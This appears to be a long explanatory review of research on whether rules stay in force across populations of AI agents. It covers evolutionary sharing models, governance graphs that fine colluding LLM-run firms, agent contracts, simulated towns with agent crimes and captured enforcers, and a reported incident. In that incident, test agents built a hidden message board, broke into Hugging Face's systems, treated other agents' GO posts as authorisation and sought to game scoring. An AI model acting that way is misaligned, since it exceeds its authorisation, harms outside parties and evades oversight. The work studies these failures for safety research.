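| Pragmatic enforcers' share of farms | Partners they accept | Beer they send to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Everyone | None |
| 50% to 85% | One another | None |
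| 85% to 95% | One another | Rises from none to half |
| Above 95% | One another | Half |

Below 50%, pragmatic enforcers act like selfish farms and grow at the same rate. Between 50% and 85%, they invest everything and find partners at least as often as selfish farms do. Above 85%, they give beer away, but selfish farms hardly ever find a partner. Pragmatic enforcers therefore never grow more slowly than selfish farms and are at least as likely to take over, so in the long run they make up the whole population at least half the time. For ten farms and the thresholds in the table, the same method puts that share of time at about 99%, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers.

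Pragmatic enforcers that share a fraction *s* must wait to start sharing until they make up at least 1/(2 − *s*) of the population, which is two-thirds when *s* is 0.5.

### A hundred farms run by a language model

Chassang also tested these constitutions on LLM agents. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. Forty farms died each round.

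A farm's constitution was its only memory. It had room for ten entries, which had to hold both principles and useful facts, such as which seeds grew best. After each round, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one entry from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. The model then revised every farm's whole constitution.

Altruists had to send at least 50% of their beer to humans. Enforcers had the same rule and also rejected partners that did not commit to sending at least 40%. Norm enforcers also rejected partners less selective than themselves. Pragmatic enforcers sent 50% if their partner had committed to sharing and 30% if not. These agents applied all their trading restrictions only if the farms had sent humans more than 40% of the beer in the previous round.

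| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units sent to humans | Units produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement reduced trade. Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of output than ordinary enforcers did, but total output was smaller, so humans received almost the same amount of beer. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but delivered 25% more beer, though with ten runs each, this difference is borderline statistically significant.

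Sharing declined over time under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with one of the first three constitutions sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. Pragmatic enforcers shared more throughout, but they also drifted. Agents usually weakened their commitment to humans, made it conditional, or crowded it out with notes on seeds and growth, and seldom deleted it. The wording of the enforcers' rule may have contributed to their drift, since they gave 50% but accepted partners that promised 40%, so a farm could cut its gift by a fifth without losing a partner.

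Late in the runs, farms were still refusing trades, which was supposed to protect sharing with humans, but by then they were sending humans very little.

The four constitutions ranked in the same order across ten runs each with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and in single runs with GPT-5 mini. But when Chassang changed how the program picked entries to rewrite, ordinary enforcers ranked above norm enforcers.

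### Selection or rewriting?

It is unclear how much of the decline came from selection. Random rewriting has a 2.5% chance of changing any given entry each round. Over 100 rounds, it would overwrite the original sharing principle at least once in about 92% of lines of descent, even if sharing did not put agents at a disadvantage. The enforcers' constitutions also mentioned humans in more than one principle, so an agent that lost the first still had a reminder to share. This could explain part of their advantage, even if refusing to trade had no effect. Chassang reports no runs with rewriting but no selection, which would separate the two effects.

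A simpler experiment did include such a control. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token, a small unit of text, that they wrote. In the control, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. The agents never learned the market's rules or their own results.

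| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Without selection, the agents drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, although with ten runs this could be chance. Charging for tokens pushed them strongly towards shorter and less accurate answers. In eight of the ten runs in that market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, and the evolved prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Mistakes spread because agents that wrote less also got more answers wrong, not because the market rewarded mistakes.

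A shared rule could disappear in the same way. Reading a partner's constitution uses computing power, so if agents have to pay for that power, those that don't check would have an advantage in the market, even if nobody profits from the breaches they miss.

### Reading a constitution exactly

Norm enforcers have to notice even a slight weakening of a partner's constitution. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that the stability of an efficient economy can depend on this kind of detection. In its model, firms own machines that make goods for people and also copy themselves. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and spends the rest of its output on goods. If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies. Firms then have no reason to give those machines much electricity,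 and the efficient economy can be stable.

Now suppose buyers see only a rough count of the copies a machine has made, with an error of up to *a* in either direction. A machine that makes *h* copies, slightly more than one, gives itself away only if the count comes out above 1 + *a*, which is impossible for an efficient machine. Let G(*x*) be the probability that the error is at most *x*. Even if buyers destroy all the copies made by any machine they catch, the excess copier's line grows in each generation by a factor of at least

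*h* × G(1 + *a* − *h*).

For example, suppose errors in the count range up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely and the likelihood reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gains 1% per generation, and buyers catch it only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5%. Halving the excess halves the gain but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. So however accurate the count is, a small enough excess still lets the line grow. Ely and Szentes prove that unless buyers can read machines perfectly, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people get no goods.

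This result depends on large errors being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its line could shrink.

Humans in this model still own the firms and control the electricity, but they can't see exactly what they are buying. Chassang instead assumes that humans have lost control and that agents can read one another's constitutions. He concedes that it may be hard to check whether an agent applies its constitution to every important decision, and suggests that agents could judge one another by their choices instead. But choices are also noisy evidence, so slight deviations could again go unnoticed.

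Letting agents read one another's programs does not guarantee that cooperative agents win, either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents play by writing programs that their opponents can read. The researchers simulated evolution starting from equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising agents. In one of the games, the payoff-maximising agents dominated.

### Farms that need no partner

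Exclusion hurts selfish farms only because no farm can make beer alone. If a farm could make *v* units by itself, a lone selfish farm among norm enforcers would invest *v* while each enforcer invested 1 − *s*, so the selfish farm would spread if *v* were greater than 1 − *s*. When enforcers give away half their beer, a selfish farm would spread if it were more than half as productive alone as with a partner.

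Chassang accepts that agents cannot police one another if production becomes concentrated and integrated. He adds that a few companies could supply most of the language models while the agents that use them remain numerous and separate. In that case, agents might still be able to police one another by refusing to trade.

### Copying ideas

In the farming game, a constitution spreads only when its farm wins another farm. In practice, agents and their users can also copy parts of what others do. Willis and colleagues simulated this by letting each user compare results with a random peer. The better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's choice of model and attitude. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also seem to have spread ideas without copying themselves.

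Chassang compares this to bacteria, which can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species. This copying makes exclusion less effective, because a selfish farm that nobody trades with can still persuade its neighbours to copy it. Copying could also help a good rule spread among existing agents without replacing them.

Chassang also compares weak safeguards to weak doses of antibiotics. A dose too weak to kill bacteria favours the resistant ones. Similarly, an agent that keeps meeting weak safeguards may learn how to get around them and pass the method on.

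### Who decides which agents multiply?

Some critics doubt that selection would favour selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that people choose which AI systems to keep and can favour traits such as docility and obedience, even in a ruthless market. They agree that systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the distinction between people's choices and natural selection is not very useful here, because companies select the AI that makes sense under the pressures they face rather than the AI they would ideally want. A company that makes its agents more competitive then does much the same thing as natural selection.

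In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. The farming game is an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks they overstate how close such a scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry*, they respond that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious harm. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it is not evidence that the danger is near.

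Breeding can also go wrong if breeders reward the wrong things. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and that multiply only if they make the choice their environment rewards. Agents that learn from experience come to balance the two as their environment does. If developers then train them where only the task is rewarded, they gradually lose what they learned. Agents with more experience of the rule take proportionally longer to lose it, while those with limited memories lose it more easily.

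A built-in prohibition would not weaken over time, but agents could not use experience to correct it if it were mistaken. In the farming game, agents can revise every principle. A sharing rule they could not rewrite would remove the main source of selfish farms, but outsiders could still build some.

### Why human groups are a poor guide

For many generations, people have kept up norms that require individual sacrifice. In 2003, Robert Boyd and colleagues explained this partly by competition between groups. Punishing free riders leaves the punisher worse off, but a group with enough punishers cooperates better and outcompetes other groups, so its customs spread. Punishment can also sustain useless rules, but *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* emphasises that competition between groups favours norms that benefit the group. Groups can also compete without violence, by attracting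 migrants and imitators.

This does not carry over to sharing with humans, because the benefit goes to humans, not the agents' own group. Suppose there are two groups of farms, and each farm trades only within its own group. One group sends half its beer to humans, and the other sends none. Each farm in the selfish group invests twice as much, so that group wins new farms twice as fast. Competition between groups therefore makes the problem worse, unless humans give the sharing group something in return that helps it grow at least as much as the beer would have.

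Some researchers doubt that human cooperation needed group selection. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without it. But this cooperation still benefits the group's own members, so it gives agents no reason to feed outsiders.

Pragmatic enforcers start refusing selfish partners only when there are enough enforcers for refusing to benefit them. This more closely matches how people behave: *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) observes that they often gang up on free riders when the benefits of doing so outweigh the losses.

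### Is a rule that bends still an invariant?

Pragmatic enforcers all obey the same rule at all times, but that rule does not preserve the system invariant "humans always get half the beer". The rule specifies when they share, and in the numerical example they send humans nothing when pragmatic enforcers make up less than 85% of the farms.

Pragmatic enforcement is also only partly stable as a norm. When pragmatic enforcers are in the majority, they grow faster than selfish farms, and the population recovers from a disturbance. When they fall below half, they grow no faster than selfish farms, so they can regain a majority only by chance.

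Chassang argues in defence that a principle can keep its meaning even if applying it depends on survival, whereas agents that comply unconditionally may disappear. This is persuasive for beer, because humans who occasionally go without are better off than humans who depend on farms that always comply and so die out. It is much less persuasive for harms that people cannot recover from. If agents refuse to help build a biological weapon only while most other agents refuse too, the rule lapses when people most need it. Work by Brennan and colleagues supports a hard prohibition where a single violation can end a deployment, provided that the prohibition is correct.

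A conditional rule also gives attackers a new target. In the LLM simulation, pragmatic enforcers relaxed most of their trading restrictions if the average share sent to humans fell below 40%. Anyone who could falsify this average could weaken enforcement on every farm at once without changing any constitution. To prevent this, the agents would need a shared record that none of them could alter.

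## Can institutions outside the agents hold the rules in place?

In the farming game, every agent carried its own copy of the rules, and over a hundred rounds most copies decayed. The alternative is to keep the rules in the agents' surroundings, where no agent can rewrite them. Speed limits work partly this way, since a driver who speeds is fined even if they forgot the limit or never cared about it.

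Computer scientists built software for this purpose long before LLM agents existed. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) traces the idea to "electronic institutions" such as AMELI, a 2004 program that enforced an organisation's rules on agents regardless of how they worked inside. Such a program can block a forbidden action before it takes effect or penalise the agent afterwards.

### A graph of good and bad standing

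*Institutional AI* proposes a structure called a governance graph. It is a published map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. Pierucci and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt lacks an "or else", so an agent obeys it only if its training or its own goals favour obeying. The graph supplies the missing part. The version they built to stop LLM-run firms from colluding works like this:

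1. Every firm starts in the state "Active". The other main states are "Warning", "Fined" and "Suspended".
2. In each round, a program called the Oracle examines public information about output, prices and market shares. It looks for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or the firms changing their output in step. The Oracle is ordinary software with fixed thresholds and contains no language model.
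3. If a sign crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case, and published instructions determine which move on the graph the case calls for.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows this move from the firm's current state and that enough time has passed since the last one. It then makes the move.
5. The new state brings a sanction. A warning costs nothing. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, rising with repeated violations. A suspended firm must produce nothing for a fixed period.
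6. Firms can return to good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that lowers a fine by one level.
7. The Controller records every case, move and sanction in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

A public file called the manifest sets out the whole graph before the firms make any decisions. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of this file, so an auditor can check which version of the rules applied.

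A simpler graph with only "Active" and "Suspended" states is easy to understand, but it punishes a small pricing anomaly as harshly as deliberate manipulation. More states allow finer distinctions, but the designer has to set more numbers and could get them wrong.

Pierucci and colleagues also claim that graphs suit large populations. Verifying 100 agents by inspection would mean checking each agent and each of the 4,950 pairs, while a graph needs checking only once, however many agents join. This claim is too optimistic, because a sanction large enough for ten agents may be too small for twenty, as it was for the assistants that shared a computing service.

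### Two firms that share out a market

The experiment uses the Cournot model, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms can each make two products. Pierucci and colleagues set out to repeat a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Each product's price started at $100 and fell by 50 cents for every unit on sale.

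The table shows three possible outcomes calculated from these numbers. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 if one firm sells everything and 0.5 if two firms split the market equally.

| Outcome | Units of each product, from the cheaper and dearer producer | Price | Profit of each firm | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 47 and 27 | $63 | $1,444 | 0.54 |
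| Firms divide the market | 60 and 0 | $70 | $1,800 | 1 |
| Firms hold back equally | 30 and 30 | $70 | $1,500 | 0.5 |

Dividing the market is a social dilemma for the firms. If one firm also makes 20 units of its rival's product, its profit rises to $2,000 and the rival's falls to $1,200. If both do so, each earns only $1,400. Firms that compete repeatedly can learn to avoid making each other's product, and customers then pay about $7 more per unit. Lin and colleagues saw GPT-based firms divide the market this way without exchanging messages.

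### A ban with and without an "or else"

Pierucci and colleagues ran the game under three regimes. In the first, the firms' only rule was to maximise long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might monitor the firms' decisions, but firms that ignored the ban faced no penalty. The third regime used the governance graph.

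The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which made six pairings with 15 runs per regime. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with competition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
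|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Overall, the difference between the ban and no governance is small enough to be chance. The ban's effect also varied by model. With Grok-4 Fast, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the ban, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The graph lowered the average grade in all six pairings.

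Written rules can help. A safety document made the coding teams' programs safer, but the coders had nothing to gain by ignoring it. The firms could gain by ignoring their rules, and they were prompted to pursue that gain.

The graph worked even though violations remained common. Across 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. The previous table suggests why the fines needed to be frequent. A firm that divides the market earns $1,800 instead of $1,444, so colluding is still more profitable unless fines take more than about 20% of the firm's profit on average. A 35% fine achieves this only if it follows at least 57% of the rounds in which the firm colludes, while a 100% fine needs to follow only about 20%.

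It is less clear that the fines themselves made the difference. In every round, the graph's notices to each firm included its own status, its rival's status, and advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm that took this advice would get a lower grade even if nobody fined it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to send the same notices without collecting the fines.

The grade also measures much the same things that the Oracle punishes. In the third outcome in the table, the firms hold back equally and customers pay $70, the same as when the firms divide the market. But neither firm specialises or dominates, so the grade would be 0. The Oracle might detect that the firms' quantities were suspiciously alike, but the firms could avoid this by keeping them slightly different. Total profit fell by 16% under the graph, which is consistent with more competition, although the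 fines may account for some of the fall. The prices customers pay would be a better test.

### Contracts that agents propose themselves

Institutions can also enforce agreements that the agents write. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied this with agents trained by reinforcement learning. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract stating who will pay whom and under what circumstances. If no other agent vetoes it, its terms are enforced automatically. The contract changes only the payoff of each action, so the agents can still act as they like.

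Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma with a contract that requires an agent that defects to pay the other 1.5. The table shows one agent's payoff.

| | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Contract | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

The contract changes each agent's best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Both agents expect a payoff of −2 if they reject the contract and −1 if they accept it, so they accept.

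The same method would work for the ten assistants. If a contract charges an assistant 0.9 for flooding the service and shares the money among the other nine users, flooding brings a loss of 0.1 instead of a gain of 0.8. All ten then hold back, and each ends at 0 instead of −1. A single veto cancels the contract for everybody, so no assistant can stay outside it and profit from the others' restraint. Enforcement is automatic, so the second-order dilemma does not arise.

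Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything that happens, one agent proposes the contract, and contracts can specify any payments up to a large limit, then the agents' total reward is as large as possible whenever no agent can gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. This is because the proposer can claim the entire gain, so it wants that gain to be as large as possible. The result can be very unfair. The proposing assistant could demand a signing fee of 1 from each of the other nine. Their users would end at −1, no worse off than without a contract, and the proposer's user would gain 9.

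In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced much more total reward than selfish learning in most of the games. In one game, cars on a narrow road delay an ambulance. The ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay and a car only 1, so the ambulance still gains after giving the cars enough of its reward to let it through. Without that transfer, the cars would have no reason to promise to give way. In the harder games, standard training often failed to find good contracts. Results improved when the agents first trained under random contracts, so that they learned the value of each one before they had to propose or accept any.

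If two or more agents can make proposals, the result may no longer be the best for the group. The researchers also designed the possible contracts for each game by hand, so the agents chose only the size of the payment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites CoopEval, a more recent comparison using LLM agents, in which contracts and mediators sustained far more cooperation in social dilemmas than repeated play or reputation did.

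Contracts help agents get what they jointly want, which may be bad for everyone else. The two firms in the Cournot game make the largest total profit by dividing the market. The theorem implies that if they could sign contracts of this kind, they would divide it and neither would be tempted to cheat, so someone outside the contract would have to forbid it.

### Markets built for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose institutions for whole markets of agents. They expect agents to form an economy that trades faster than people can follow, and they worry that a crash in it could spread to the human economy. One safeguard would be a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. This barrier could never be complete, because an agent economy fully sealed off from people would be useless to people.

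They would also use auctions to settle conflicts between users. Suppose two assistants want the same hotel room for their users. If every user starts with the same amount of agent currency, the assistant whose user cares more can bid higher and pay the other to give way. The other can later spend this money on something its own user wants more. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed that after such an auction, nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. But equal budgets do not guarantee a fair contest, because a more capable assistant may bid more cleverly.

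If a suspended agent can return under a new name, suspension has almost no effect on it. One person could also use a thousand fake agents to collect a thousand starting budgets. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want each agent to have a lasting digital identity and signed records of its past conduct. An agent's owner would also have to prove that they are a unique human to claim some benefits.

Oversight would have three levels. Automated monitors would watch the market in real time and pass suspicious cases to an automated judge, which could freeze accounts. Only the hardest cases would go to human experts. All three levels would rely on a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions.

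None of this has been tested as a whole system. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised pilots on limited tasks, such as running a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

### Experiments on communities of AI scientists

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, the sociologist Petter Törnberg (2026) proposes testing which institutions work by giving matched populations of AI research agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. For example, agents in one population might have to review others' papers before publishing their own, while in another population reviewing would be voluntary. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one rule like this in human societies, because those societies differ in so many ways at once.

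He wants to measure the quality of the science separately from whether the agents keep to the goals that people set and avoid unauthorised coordination. Researchers could test the quality of the science by planting known errors in manuscripts and counting how many the agents find. A set of rules might improve the science while making the agents harder to control.

Science is a useful test case because AI agents undermine some of the conditions its institutions depend on. The time it took to write a paper used to limit how many needed review, and each researcher had one reputation to protect. Agents can write papers quickly, and owners can copy or replace their agents. Several reviewers may also run on the same model and miss the same mistake. Törnberg's remedies include holding human operators accountable for their agents, choosing reviewers that run on different models, and recording each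 review before the reviewers see one another's.

He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that puts several of these ideas into practice. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions, and a public log records every decision. He runs the journal himself and reports no results from it. He expects problems, including superficial reviews written only to earn credits, agents that trade favourable reviews, and established reviewers who entrench their own power.

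There is already some reason to doubt that the rules will matter more than the agents. Shen and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than the structure of the consultancies they studied. But they did not vary rewards or penalties, which are central to Törnberg's proposal.

### When the enforcer cheats

All these designs require a lot of trust in whoever runs them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when that trust is misplaced. They built a simulated town in which ten agents, all using the same Grok model, worked, talked and voted. The agents could also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and set fire to buildings.

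In one study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran a central server that checked every action. When that organisation ran the server honestly, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. In another setup, a shared record replaced the server, and every organisation held a copy and checked each action itself. The same attempts to cheat then led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

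The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest server. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. A population of agents may therefore not notice or not mind that somebody has captured its institutions.

Two of the three researchers designed the technology behind the shared record. The result supports the principle that each party should be able to verify enforcement, but it does not show how well the record would withstand a determined attacker, because the agents had no means of attacking it.

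### Blocking and punishing

An earlier study in the same town compared blocking crimes with punishing them. The table gives the total number of crimes across five runs of each approach. One agent, Anchor, committed most of them. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

| Enforcement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
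| Sanctions, with proof as uncertain as in human policing | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with certain proof from signed records | 260 | 9 |
| Software that blocks crimes | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions did not restrain Anchor, though they may have restrained the other agents. This was a weak test of punishment, because agents could report crimes only at the police station and rarely did. In a later study, agents could report from anywhere, and signed records proved 92% of the reports. Even then, an agent's next crime typically came one hour of game time after a sanction.

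Fines seemed to work much better on the Cournot firms, probably because the firms were instructed to maximise profit and fines reduced it. Anchor was instructed to cause conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. A sanction deters an agent only if it interferes with the agent's goals, so a designer who does not know those goals cannot be sure a sanction will work.

Blocking a forbidden act works whatever the agent wants, but only if the software can recognise the act. This is easy in a simulated town where each kind of crime, such as a punch, is a separate command. Collusion is much harder to block because each action may be acceptable on its own, as with the guards that Pandey and colleagues studied. A firm that makes 60 units of one product and none of the other may simply be responding to its costs. An institution usually has to wait for a pattern to appear and then decide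 whether it shows collusion.

Such decisions will sometimes be wrong. Pierucci and colleagues set the Oracle's thresholds to avoid punishing honest competitors and accepted that it would miss some collusion in the early rounds. Stricter thresholds would catch more but could also deter firms from specialising in what they do best.

### Acting where nobody is looking

An institution can enforce rules only on what it observes. The Oracle observes quantities and prices but not private messages, and the shared record in the simulated town does not show whether an agent's statement is misleading. Agents may also avoid an institution altogether. In the public goods game that Piedrahita and colleagues ran, reasoning models did this by joining the group without sanctions. To prevent this, membership would have to be compulsory, or valuable enough that agents would not stay outside. A marketplace could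 make it so by excluding unregistered agents, provided they had nowhere else to trade.

Enforcement can also stop, for instance if a server fails or an operator runs out of money. *PAVE* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by simulated agents, notes that the earlier experiments it reviews did not test whether agents return to obeying the rules after enforcement is withdrawn. If agents obey only because of the sanctions, a short interruption could bring back the old behaviour. Agents that also had the rules in their own instructions might keep obeying for longer.

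### Rules made for one game

Pierucci and colleagues accept that no single graph suits every setting. A market may need several levels of warning to distinguish price experiments from a cartel. A forum may have to remove a dangerous post at once, because a series of warnings would take too long to prevent the harm. A fishery needs a running total of the catch. Pierucci and colleagues hope that the basic structure of states, sanctions and ways to regain good standing will carry over, with new signals for each setting.

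The evidence for this is thin. The researchers tried several sets of fines and credits in the Cournot game before choosing the one they tested, so its success shows that designers can tune a graph to a game they know. The test involved only two firms that could not message each other. Nobody knows whether the same thresholds would work for twenty firms that can.

Agents also adapt to the exact wording of a rule. In one run in the simulated town, the software limited the number of each type of crime. When the agents reached the limit on intimidation, they turned to punching. In another run, the software blocked every crime, but seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy, which the rule against violence did not address.

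Designers will therefore need to revise the rules as they learn. Törnberg wants people to base these revisions on experiments and to keep the final say over goals and acceptable risks. But the power to revise rules also creates an opportunity for capture. An operator able to raise the Oracle's thresholds quietly could protect a favoured firm without falsifying the log. Publishing the rules with a digital fingerprint would expose the change to anyone who compared the versions, so some party with an interest in the outcome has to keep checking.

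## What rules have large groups of agents made for themselves?

In nearly all the work so far, researchers either wrote the rules or designed the game in which agents had to find them. A few large groups of agents have formed with much less planning, and researchers can check the models and experiments against these groups. The best-documented group formed against its developer's intentions.

### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

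In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string by using one specified flaw in a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the same store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there as folder names. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

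Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the fullest account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

Nobody told the agents to form a group, and their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, but their training probably encouraged them to work together. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it trains models to work in teams when they have a tool for doing so, and it believes this habit spread to settings without the tool. During training in May, agents had already begun leaving each other notes in the software store. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the store in early July, but agents started a new board within days. Most of them ran on an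 unreleased research model that had trained while the earlier board existed, so erasing the messages did not remove the habit.

The agents on the board also shared a problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents claiming to be from OpenAI posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. According to Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), the agents were mainly pooling answers to a web-research task. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found more such sites.

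### Names, mailboxes and signatures

The agent that founded the main ExploitGym board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and asked for ideas. It began its message with "zz", probably because the agents' usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put such messages at the top. Others copied the prefix, since messages without it were less likely to be read. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They labelled questions, answers and results, and often ended a message with the label to use in a reply.

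Mailboxes took longer to catch on. By the evening of 9 July the board was so crowded that one agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea. A few minutes after that, it wanted to write to another agent that had no mailbox, so it posted publicly. About five hours later, that agent began using the second agent's mailbox and made one of its own. Later, an agent copied the design of a mailbox that was seven minutes old. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 19,500 messages in mailboxes.

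A mailbox is useless until others write to it, so the first attempt could fail even though the idea was good. A name in the naming game also works only if others use it, but agents in that game saw only their own recent encounters. On the board, any agent could see a convention working for others before trying it.

Agents adopted digital signatures faster than they had adopted mailboxes. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. An important coordinator soon announced that go-aheads would need a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Within two and a half hours, 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 messages. A signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and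 at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. A later wave of agents found the board and also adopted signing, so the convention outlasted some of the agents that started it.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

The agents also made rules for sharing files and equipment. An "owner" was in charge of a resource, and agents used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. A successor to the founder, which had the same task and a larger budget, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, although nobody had appointed a leader.

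The clearest success comes from a small team, described by Wijk and colleagues, in which only one agent, B, was allowed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled that a third agent had once waited for a set time before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D. Within a few days, the team had a rule, an exception for emergencies and a precedent for using that exception.

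Other cases went worse. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. A third noted that many agents were breaking a hold but decided to keep to it. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent complains that another was blocking its team's work with its traffic and had ignored requests to pause.

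The rules could also replace an agent's own judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A different agent, which had obtained access to a cloud computing service, reasoned that it was free to explore because no HOLD forbade it. Neither the board nor the agent that posted GO had the right to give permission.

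The group therefore had working norms, which mostly served its own project. They kept agents from spoiling one another's work and helped them attack an outside company more effectively. The agents often followed these norms, but doing so did little to protect anyone outside the group.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag this way. They called an agent that had already seen its calculated flag "poisoned".

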